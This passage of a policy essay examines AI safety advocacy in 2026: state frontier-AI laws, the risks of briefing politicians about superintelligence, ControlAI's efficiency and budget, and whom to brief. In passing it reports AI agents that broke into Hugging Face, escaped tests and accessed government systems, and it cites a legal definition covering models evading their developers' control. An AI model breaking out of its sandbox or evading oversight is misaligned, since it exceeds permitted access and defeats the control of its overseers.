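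Schumer's record is a reason for caution. He was already majority leader when he organised the 2023 briefings. The following May, he and his three colleagues published a roadmap that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and left most of the rule-making to committees. Mitt Romney, then 77, introduced a bipartisan bill on extreme AI risks that December, about two weeks before he retired. No major safety law followed, even though Schumer knew the argument and controlled the Senate floor.

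Schumer's demands in September also had little to do with misalignment. He wanted a classified briefing on frontier AI testing, China's access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. Chris Van Hollen, whom he beat for the leadership, had described the danger more plainly. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Sanders wants a ban, while others prefer safety reviews or mandatory incident reports.

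Trump can veto any AI bill Congress passes until January 2029. Congress could attach AI rules to a bill he would find hard to reject, such as the annual defence bill. He vetoed that bill in 2020, and Congress overrode him. But the officials deciding whether to block a dangerous model would still answer to him, because all three December proposals put the new regulator in a department led by his appointee.

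### The states went first

States have got further than Congress, mostly with less demanding bills. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down completely. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security.

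A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It has no shutdown requirement, but it makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The legislature's version would have banned companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the text closer to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from 1 January 2027 developers with annual revenue over $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered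 developer's annual revenue.

An Illinois law signed in July is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits don't begin until 2028.

Belief in existential risk helped to start this process, at least in California, where an organisation founded on that belief sponsored the first bill. The advocates probably wouldn't have done the work without it. Its influence remains in SB 53, which includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user in its definition of catastrophic risk. But the law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, so a legislator could vote for it with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon in mind. The 2021 survey of state legislators also suggested that politicians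 can want to regulate AI without having heard about extinction, so they probably didn't need to believe in existential risk to vote yes.

Europe got a similar result through experts. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can comply and names loss of control as one of these risks. Bengio was among the experts who led the drafting of the code. The European Parliament had voted for the Act more than a year earlier, so its members didn't need to accept the argument about loss of control, or even know of it, for it to shape the rules.

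### Awareness, incidents and requests from companies

NC12 is the clearest case of a proposal that came from awareness alone. Sobel tabled it four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and nearly six months before Coxon resigned. No large company was asking for it, and its drafters included the campaigners who had briefed its supporters. ControlAI had gone from having no contacts in Parliament to a draft law in fifteen months, but awareness was not enough to get NC12 a vote.

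The government's own amendment in October is harder to explain. Ministers rejected the kill switch on 11 September, after the break-in and Coxon's post, so neither had immediately changed their minds. Over the following month they heard from more than 70 worried parliamentarians and saw the alarm in America. But NCC Group notes that the government had already sought new powers through the Bill in late August, so some of the change began before Coxon said anything. Incidents probably mattered most. When the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee explained in November why trust in AI had suffered, it pointed to agents that had broken out of tests and got into government systems. The campaign may still have influenced ministers' choice of this Bill, since its supporters had spent months pointing out the gap in it. One supporter, Chris Bloore, co-sponsored NC12 and sits on the committee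 that asked for a power to stop dangerous models.

An American case suggests that a government can act without accepting the argument. In early August, a few weeks after the break-in, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before release. The break-in may not be the reason, because the administration was already worried about who could use powerful models. In the June debate on the cyber Bill, the MP Chi Onwurah mentioned the administration's recent decision to withdraw foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. National security can explain both measures, and officials could support them without believing in extinction risk. That motive also limits what the measures are likely to achieve, because a government worried about foreigners using a model may be happy for Americans to build a more powerful one.

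Companies' requests seem to help most with laws that place little burden on them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI supported the law on independent auditors for AI that California enacted this September. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which several large companies fought. A few cases can't prove that the industry decides which bills survive, and Newsom gave other reasons for his veto, but the pattern should worry anyone who hopes for a ban.

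Requests like these from AI executives can reassure a politician who already wants to regulate, but they can also give a hostile one a reason to refuse. In September Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. In Congress, Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, used this against Johnson, saying that everyone wanted regulation, "including the industry". Johnson answered that Congress should meet with the executives. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out detailed legislation, including outside testing and a government power to block risky training. The Trump adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

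Sunak's conversion was the most productive of these cases, but even there the causes are hard to separate. He acted before any serious incident, so awareness of the risk must have been much of the reason. But some of that awareness came from the heads of three AI companies, who met him in his office, and he settled for voluntary testing, which those companies were willing to accept.

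## Can telling politicians about superintelligence do harm?

Telling politicians about superintelligence could do harm, because an advocate can't control what they conclude from the warning. Rishi Sunak heard that AI might escape human control and set up an institute to test AI systems. Another head of government could hear the same warning and order the country's best engineers to build superintelligence before a rival does. The idea of building it first has been popular in Washington.

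### Building it first

Every advocate has to say that superintelligence would be extraordinarily powerful, since nobody would fear it otherwise. Politicians may find this easier to believe than the claim that it could be misaligned, because they know what it is like for a rival country to have a better weapon, while no government has yet faced a superintelligence with its own goals.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended that Congress set up a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project top priority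 for supplies. According to *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, that priority could give the government first claim on every AI chip Nvidia sells.

The public record suggests that AI safety advocates did not talk the commissioners into this, though it would be damning if they had. The commission heard 59 witnesses at six hearings that year. The agenda for its February technology hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024), lists nine of them, including a lawyer, a cybersecurity executive and several think tank researchers. None of the nine came from a leading AI company or a group campaigning about extinction. The commission also received private briefings, some of them classified.

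Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea. Kuiken was a former Senate aide, and The Washington Times (2024) quotes his warning that if China got there first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, advised the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir. Helberg said that "China is racing towards AGI", Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters. But *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* reports no other mention of AGI in the commission's nearly 800-page report, and no justification for the project.

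Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of such a system. He said there were "definitely risks along the way", but that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He had evidently heard of the danger, and it hadn't changed his plan. His answer assumes that whichever government builds the system will control it, which people who argue that AI is an existential risk dispute.

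Some people have understood the danger much better and still wanted to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on alignment at OpenAI before he published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a widely read essay arguing that AGI was close and that the free world's survival depended on getting there before China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how similar ideas spread through the Biden administration after ChatGPT's release. Officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Some of the people and research centres that influenced them had come to AI through worries about global catastrophe. Transformer had no obvious reason to exaggerate this, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), paid for some of that work.

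In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read a well-known scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity. Asked whether the government could pause development if it had to, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Reading about the risk may have led him to focus on competition with China.

The best reply is that politicians would talk about a race even if nobody told them about superintelligence. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. The following year, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he warned them that regulation could help Chinese competitors. Some of Donald Trump's advisers don't expect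 AGI soon but still talk about winning, which for David Sacks means that the world runs on American technology.

This makes briefings less harmful, and the harm comes mainly from briefing politicians who had not yet thought about AGI. For a politician who already wants to beat China, the new information is that the winner might lose control. But a third of the members of Congress who took AGI seriously in January 2026 saw it mainly as a race, so the danger isn't negligible.

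China may not be in the race that Kuiken wanted to win. According to Transformer, its main national plan for AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on getting AI into ordinary industries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race, and warns that American policy could provoke it. A politician who fears China as a rival and absorbs only half of the argument might therefore help provoke it into racing.

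So far the main damage has been to regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that both American parties want any AI rules to leave the country free to outcompete China. No Manhattan Project for AI has followed, though. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the predictions in *Situational Awareness*, found in May 2026 that Congress had not provided the trillions Aschenbrenner expected and that export controls on China had loosened.

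A briefer can reduce the danger of encouraging a race by asking for something that would make no sense in one. For example, AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* recommends that the government prepare to coordinate with its adversaries. A senator who agrees to that has at least understood that superintelligence endangers the adversary too.

### Losing credibility

The anonymous House Democrat who thought Jacob Coxon was wrong told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still agreed that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI, so the damage was more to the advocate's credibility than to the lawmaker's concern about AI. But advocates need politicians to keep responding to them, and an office that has dismissed one advocate may dismiss others too.

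This is one lawmaker's opinion, and in the same week dozens of others responded to the same prediction by calling for action. ControlAI's briefers talk openly about extinction, and most of their British signatories signed after a meeting, so alarming claims don't put everyone off. The greater danger may come later, when people check whether the prediction came true by its date.

Warning politicians about extinction can discredit the person who warns them, even if the risk is real. Evan Hubinger estimates the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. If the true figure is exactly 10%, there is a 90% chance that humanity will still be alive in 2036, and politicians will remember him as the man who said AI would kill them. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to credit his warning. Coxon said only that AI *could* kill us all by the end of the decade, but few people will remember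 that qualification by 2030.

Opponents may declare a forecast wrong before its date has passed. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer, although many of the forecasts he was dismissing had years left to run. Sceptics seem to lose less credibility when they are wrong. Brookings' confident dismissal of automated AI research in July 2025 now looks mistaken, but Brookings will hardly be invited to testify less often because of it.

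Preventing a disaster can also make the warnings look mistaken. Programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug, and when computers kept working on 1 January 2000, many people decided that there had never been a problem. If a treaty stopped companies from building superintelligence, its supporters could never show that they had prevented anything.

Dated predictions can also help an advocate who chooses the right things to predict. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that most of the essay's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, while most of its political ones were not. A briefer who says in March that AI agents will be doing week-long programming jobs by December gives the politician something to check. She has a reason to listen to the next prediction if this one comes true, and a failure would only show that the briefer was wrong about programming,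 not about extinction.

She will still ask when the danger will arrive. An honest answer, though less memorable than a date, is that nobody knows, but some people inside the companies fear it could be within five years, which is soon enough to justify starting to prepare.

### Becoming partisan

Any federal AI law will need Republican support, at least until Trump leaves office in January 2029. If Republicans come to mock fear of extinction as a Democratic cause, no serious law will pass before then, however many Democrats an advocate convinces.

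There are already signs of this. YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity had risen sharply among liberals since 2023 but hardly moved among conservatives. Solender reports that the calls for urgent action in September came mostly from Democrats, many of whom spoke of AI as something to tackle after winning the midterms. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said that Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. Trump called the danger a hoax a few days later, which made it even harder for Republicans to take it seriously, because doing so now meant contradicting him.

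Joint appearances don't prevent this. In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker, appeared with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in an advertisement calling for action on climate change. Three years later, while seeking the Republican presidential nomination, he called it probably the dumbest thing he had done in recent years. The pairing of Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon could end the same way if either of them runs in a primary.

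Opponents can use the race with China to make the issue partisan. Transformer reports that conservatives accused Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he held his panel with Chinese scientists in April 2026. The head of the American Edge Project, a policy group that Meta funds, said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. A politician who asks for a treaty has to talk to the other side, and opponents can attack her for it.

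But private briefings are a small part of the problem. Trump was reacting to a viral post and to executives asking for regulation, and nobody had briefed the voters in YouGov's polls. AI is also less partisan than this suggests. Republicans Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz are both working on AI bills, and majorities in both parties want strict regulation. In Britain, where ControlAI has relied heavily on private meetings, MPs from three parties and an independent signed the amendment for a shutdown power. British politics differs in many ways, but the amendment at least shows that the argument can win support from more than one party.

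In Zelizer's experiment, though, briefings drove American state legislators further apart. An advocate who briefs whoever replies first will probably brief more Democrats, and each success will make the cause look more Democratic. It would be better to make an extra effort to reach Republicans early, and to send someone they have reason to trust.

### Crowding out present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, accepts that AI may bring long-term dangers. But in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue on its behalf that talk of superintelligence distorts politics. They object partly to the arithmetic behind it, in which counting every future generation makes even a 1% chance of extinction outweigh anything that happens only to people alive now, such as discrimination by an algorithm. Using the 1%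 in a calculation also makes it look like a measurement when it is a guess.

They also think the subject suits the companies, whose profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. Either way, a company can pay for research on superintelligence and look responsible without answering for the harm its products do today. The pair cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to alignment research, and a fellow its programme placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of the four senators who ran the 2023 AI forums. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly complains that governments set up taskforces on hypothetical systems while laws on labour and surveillance fall behind.

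Some of this is persuasive, because an advocate who tells a politician that extinction outweighs everything else leaves her no way to weigh it against other duties. But the argument about profits applies only to research funding. A permanent ban on superintelligence would hurt the largest AI companies more than almost any rule on discrimination would. The forums are also a poor example of capture by people worried about extinction, since most of the forums dealt with other subjects and the senators' roadmap mainly asked for money for AI research.

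Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk distract ordinary people from AI's immediate harms, in three experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans online in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. In the first and third experiments, people then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third, they rated how likely such outcomes were and how much they would matter.

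The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

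In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the correction. The third experiment, which was larger and partly a replication, found no such drop, so the difference was probably due to chance. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

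This is good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't stop someone from caring about bias, but weak evidence about parliaments, which have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions the experiments leave open.

The limited evidence on institutions is mixed. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AlgorithmWatch fears this kind of narrowing, although the government's stated reasons were crime and national security, not extinction. In autumn 2025, however, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed both SB 53, which includes a clause on models evading control, and a law protecting children from companion chatbots within about two weeks. Both subjects were in the news, each bill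 had its own sponsors, and neither had to fail for the other to pass.

Critics who see present harms neglected also tend to assume that talk of extinction is the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes this reasoning. Investment in AI and fear of AI did rise together, but the success of ChatGPT would explain both. Present harms also received little political attention long before anyone in Parliament had heard of superintelligence.

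Concern about nearer dangers can also distract politicians from superintelligence. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers. The committee did not rule out catastrophe, and the Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. If the threat is real, peers lost time by treating it as a distraction.

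### Frightened laws and captured regulators

Fear can lead legislators to pass bad laws quickly. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Only one senator voted against it, and many members of Congress later regretted how much surveillance it allowed. A serious AI incident could lead to a similar law, such as one that gave the government sweeping powers over everyone's computers but did little about misalignment.

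In September 2026, Congress was alarmed for weeks but passed no major AI law, which suggests that for now inaction is a bigger problem than haste. An incident that killed people might change this. Having careful bills ready would then help, but it wouldn't guarantee a good law, because any bill that is already drafted has an advantage, whether or not it is good. The Justice Department had wanted parts of the Patriot Act for years before the September 11 attacks gave it the chance to get them passed.

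David Sacks worries instead that the fear is a business strategy. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. A large company can afford a hundred people to fill in safety reports and a small one can't, so the large company may welcome rules that would ruin its rivals. Sacks repeated the charge when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed federal legislation in November 2026.

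Amodei had answered in 2025 that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also said the company had supported exempting firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue from SB 53. The exemption is a better answer than the appeal to motive, because anyone can check it and a law that applies only to large companies is unlikely to protect them from start-ups. New York's law has the same threshold.

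It doesn't fully answer the objection, though, and Deborah Raji's 2023 warning about licensing still applies. A $500 million threshold protects a new company, but a mid-sized one would face the same reporting duties as a rival many times its size. Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before release, which is riskier still because the officials who decide would depend on the leading companies for technical knowledge. A developer who lets anyone download a model might also be unable to meet a shutdown requirement, which would benefit companies that keep their models to themselves.

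Politicians should ask the same questions of the people who oppose regulation. Sacks has invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI, according to Transformer. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and used the rivalry to argue for measures such as looser copyright rules. Companies frighten politicians about China at least as readily as about extinction, and a senator who has never heard of misalignment is no better protected from them.

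### What a briefer can control

Briefers can mostly avoid losing credibility by not giving dates for the end of the world and by admitting uncertainty. The risk of regulatory capture depends on what they ask for and who funds them. Sacks would have little basis for accusing an advocate of seeking capture if she had no AI company's backing and asked for independent testing only of companies with high revenue.

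Advocates can only partly control whether the issue becomes partisan. They can choose which politicians to visit and whom to send, but they can't stop a president from calling the danger a hoax or Democrats from campaigning on it. Extinction risk competes with present harms because parliamentary time is limited, though advocates make the competition worse when they tell a politician that nothing else matters.

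Unlike the other harms, the risk of encouraging a race comes from the subject itself, because explaining why superintelligence could kill everyone means describing something that any government might want. If the hypothetical Senator Marsh is told that such a machine might exist within ten years, she may think of the power it would give China. So before the meeting ends, the briefer should ask her what she would do if she learned that China was a year ahead. If she says she would build faster, she has learned that AI will be powerful but not that nobody knows how to control it, and it would have been safer not to brief her.

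## Is it worth the cost, and who should be briefed first?

Briefing politicians is cheap by the standards of American politics. ControlAI has about three people briefing British parliamentarians, while the two sides in the American fight over AI regulation spent more than $20 million this year on a single congressional primary. Whether a briefing achieves enough to justify even a small cost depends a great deal on which politician receives it.

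### How efficient is ControlAI?

In June 2026, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They concluded that ControlAI's work in Parliament was among the fastest and most resource-efficient advocacy in recent British history, and that donors should give it more money. They have ties to ControlAI, took much of their data from it, and let it comment on a draft. They disclose all this and ask for criticism.

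We can check this against their own figures. The table leaves out two of the eight campaigns because one collected pledges from voters and the other signed up local councillors through an online form.

| Campaign | Aim | Politicians signed up | Time | Parliamentary staff | Sign-ups per worker per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 31 |
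| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Opposing net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Greener Conservative policy | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
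| Results UK | Action on global poverty | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |

ControlAI signed up supporters efficiently, but not unusually so, and Zero Hour may have done better. All of Zero Hour's supporters were MPs or members of the House of Lords, whereas 32 of ControlAI's sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Counting only MPs and peers, ControlAI signed up about 23 supporters per worker per year, near the bottom of Zero Hour's range.

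ControlAI's defenders can fairly point out that Zero Hour started in 2020, after Parliament had set a net zero target and declared a climate emergency, while ControlAI had to begin by explaining what superintelligence was. They can also point out that Zero Hour had about 15 people, mostly volunteers, and more than 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs. Counting everyone in each organisation, ControlAI signed up 6 to 10 politicians per person per year and Zero Hour about 3. The claim that ControlAI was fast is better supported than the claim that it was efficient, since it gained supporters about twice as fast as Zero Hour.

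Signatures don't last, though. The Conservative Environment Network fell from over 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. Counting signatures also doesn't measure whether a campaign leads to a law. The Big Ask looks inefficient in the table, but it ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008.

ControlAI's more demanding measure is how often a politician it has briefed goes on to speak or write publicly about extinction or preventing superintelligence. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour put the British total at 21 in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, when the group had about 120 signatories. A speech shows more commitment than a signature, so donors should probably watch this number more closely than the signature count.

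### What ControlAI would do with $50 million

Miotti runs ControlAI, and the April 2026 essay is an appeal to large donors. It doesn't state the group's current budget. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025, so if each cost $150,000 a year, it spent at most about $2.2 million on staff, plus whatever it spent on advertising.

With $50 million a year, it would hire about 18 people to brief Congress and 6 to work on state legislators. It would also match its British effort in every other G7 country and in the EU's institutions, and spend $16 million on advertisements. Miotti and colleagues think this budget would give roughly a 10% chance of an international ban on superintelligence, and that $500 million a year would give about 30%. They say they reached these probabilities "mostly by gut feeling".

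They list six things that would have to go right. For example, extinction risk would have to become a top-ten issue in the United States and two or three other major countries, and then the major powers would have to join a ban or its supporters be strong enough to deter those who refused. For all six to have a 10% chance together, each would need about a 68% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened. That is generous for these two, given that only 6% of American voters named AI among their top two issues this summer. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of all six would be under 2%.

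Even on ControlAI's numbers, the first $50 million buys 10 percentage points and the next $450 million buys only 20 more, so each later dollar buys less than a quarter as much.

The plan to brief Congress is more believable than the plan to ban superintelligence. Eighteen advocates could meet all 535 members within three to six months if each held 5 to 10 meetings a month. The British advisers each managed about three a month. In its first months in America, ControlAI had roughly one person, who met 18 members of Congress and got into more than 90 offices. Miotti and colleagues say this took five months, and lgonza says about nine. Meeting staff is much easier than meeting members, and Miotti and colleagues admit that their advocates might spend much of their time with staff.

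### An advocacy group that ran out of money

Jason Green-Lowe made the case for this kind of work when he ran the Center for AI Policy. He argued that a good safety technique tends to spread by itself because engineers want their systems to work, but a good law costs somebody money, so it makes no progress until a politician champions it. Politicians also won't find such proposals on their own. Green-Lowe imagined a congressional aide who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with 20 topics, each with 25 competing proposals. That leaves one hour a year for each proposal, so the aide won't read a technical paper but might remember a conversation.

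Green-Lowe's calculation describes an ordinary month fairly well, although aides don't divide their time evenly and AI got far more than an even share of it in September 2026.

The Center for AI Policy has since closed without getting the strong safety law it wanted from Congress. It had made some poor hires, and its sympathisers also blame funders who preferred research to advocacy. It closed before any alarm about AI that might have made its contacts in Congress useful. Nobody knows which year will matter, so a donor who pays for one year of briefings may get very little.

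Groups that lobby or educate politicians about AI are small. The AI Policy Network (AIPN), a lobby group, told donors in 2025 that it needed at least $400,000 for the rest of the year. About 65% of its money went on core staff and 20% on outside lobbying firms. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which polls voters and sends educational material to Congress, spent $1.12 million of its charitable funds in 2025 and planned to spend $3.87 million in 2026.

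### What is one briefing worth?

Here is a rough calculation for a briefing in Congress. Every number in it is a guess, some better than others.

- **A briefing costs $10,000.** If each of ControlAI's three British advisers costs $150,000 a year, their 160 or so meetings cost a little under $4,000 each. Charging the whole organisation's staff to those meetings raises this to between $11,000 and $19,000.
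- **One briefing in ten convinces a member who would otherwise have stayed unconvinced.** This is well below ControlAI's signing rate, which probably overstates how many politicians it persuades, but above the effect of about five percentage points in the best experiment on American legislators.
- **The outcome at stake is a strong federal AI safety law** that would otherwise fail.
- **The law lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000.** With eight billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives on average, ignoring future generations.

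The last number needed is the chance that one more convinced member makes the difference between the law passing and failing.

| Chance that one more convinced member changes the outcome | Lives saved per briefing, on average | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 800 | $12.50 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 40 | $250 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 | $12,500 |

The best health charities save a life for about $5,000. Briefings are a better use of money only if the chance is better than 1 in 40,000, so someone can agree with everything else here and still reach the opposite conclusion by estimating that chance differently.

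For an ordinary member, 1 in 2,000 may be about right. That is the product of three assumed probabilities: 20% that a strong bill reaches a floor vote, 1% that a single vote decides the result, and 25% that a bill that passes then survives the other chamber and the president. A committee chair can make a difference without a close vote. If her support has a 10% chance of saving a bill that would otherwise die in committee, and such a bill has a 10% chance of becoming law, the result is 1 in 100. For anyone who is sure that Donald Trump will veto every serious AI bill, the bottom row applies, at least until 2029.

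The law's effect on extinction risk matters just as much. For a sceptic who thinks it would lower the risk by only 1 in 10 million, every cost in the table is a thousand times higher. *Epistemic Spot Check* reworks a similar calculation about donating to a congressional campaign and criticises the original for using single figures where ranges would be better, a criticism that also applies here.

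Briefing politicians can also have negative expected value. Suppose a politician who decides that her country must build superintelligence first would do as much harm if she got her way as one convinced of the extinction risk would do good, but is ten times as likely to get her way because racing is popular in Washington. The expected harm then cancels the expected benefit if one in eleven of the politicians whom briefings influence comes away wanting to race, and nobody has counted how many do.

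### Whom to see first

The people most worth briefing are those with power over the agenda. A small American advocacy group could sensibly start this winter with the incoming committee chairs and their senior staff, then move on to party leaders, national security officials, younger members likely to rise, and finally everybody else. Briefing a head of government would be worth more than briefing any of them, but hardly any advocate can get a meeting with one.

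**Committee chairs** should be briefed first because they have power over bills and many of them will be new in January. Maria Cantwell, for instance, is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee. Many of the others are over 70, so an advocate who ranks politicians by power will visit many older ones without considering age.

**Staff** should have the same priority for briefings as the committee chairs they work for. State legislators responded better to briefings from an insider than from an outside campaigner, which suggests persuading aides who can then persuade their senators. Aides change jobs often, but they take what they have learned to the next office.

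They will also check what a briefer tells them, sometimes with AI. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. In it, 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, and about as many said experts do. So an aide may well ask a chatbot whether the briefer was right, and the chatbot's maker may be a company the briefer wants to restrain.

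Party leaders matter almost as much, but some have already heard the argument. Another briefing would probably teach Chuck Schumer little. A drafted bill and a list of the senators who would vote for it might help him more.

**Heads of government** can act fastest, as Rishi Sunak did, but they can also do the most harm if they decide to race to build AI. They rarely meet advocates, so it makes more sense to approach advisers they already trust, and to accept a meeting with the leader if offered.

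**Officials** would negotiate any treaty, which is why Miotti and colleagues want to brief the offices responsible for national security and foreign affairs. Officials often keep their jobs when governments change, but they can't overrule politicians. Professional lobbyists seem to target whoever will make the next decision. Bloomberg Law's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026) describes them shifting their attention from the White House to lawmakers in March, a week after the administration published its plan for AI legislation.

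Briefing **younger members** makes the most sense if superintelligence is a long way off. If it could arrive within five years, briefing them is worth about as much as briefing any other ordinary member.

**Backbenchers** are the easiest lawmakers to meet. In Canada, ControlAI's only employee had no previous policy experience but briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and several parliamentary hearings on AI risk followed. Backbenchers can also pass the argument on to their colleagues. A small group doesn't have time to meet hundreds of them one at a time, but it may be able to brief many at once. AIPN reports that its head of government affairs, Mark Beall, briefed the House Democratic Caucus about superintelligence. A session like that can reach dozens of members, including some who would never have answered an email.

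In Britain the government usually controls the Commons, so the order of briefings should be different. ControlAI already has 93 supporters at Westminster, but its amendment never got a vote. Ten meetings with ministers and their special advisers would probably help it more now than another hundred supporters.

### Elections

Donors can also try to influence Congress by changing who sits in it. Most of the money in AI politics this year went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

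Of the two networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. It launched with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have each given it $25 million, which together equals the yearly budget ControlAI hopes for. Its rival, Public First, which is unrelated to the polling firm of the same name, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of the $80 million arrived in ten days in June.

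Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Stan puts the spending at over $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, 42% of everything the networks spent on primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network got much for its money, at least on the issue it cared about.

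The calculation that *Epistemic Spot Check* reworks counted only the chance that donations would decide Bores's race. The donations' wider effects may have been larger. Sledge suggests that this one primary pushed the industry out of public view, and found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of their general-election money went to candidates in safe seats. That money may still buy goodwill, which helps lobbyists get meetings.

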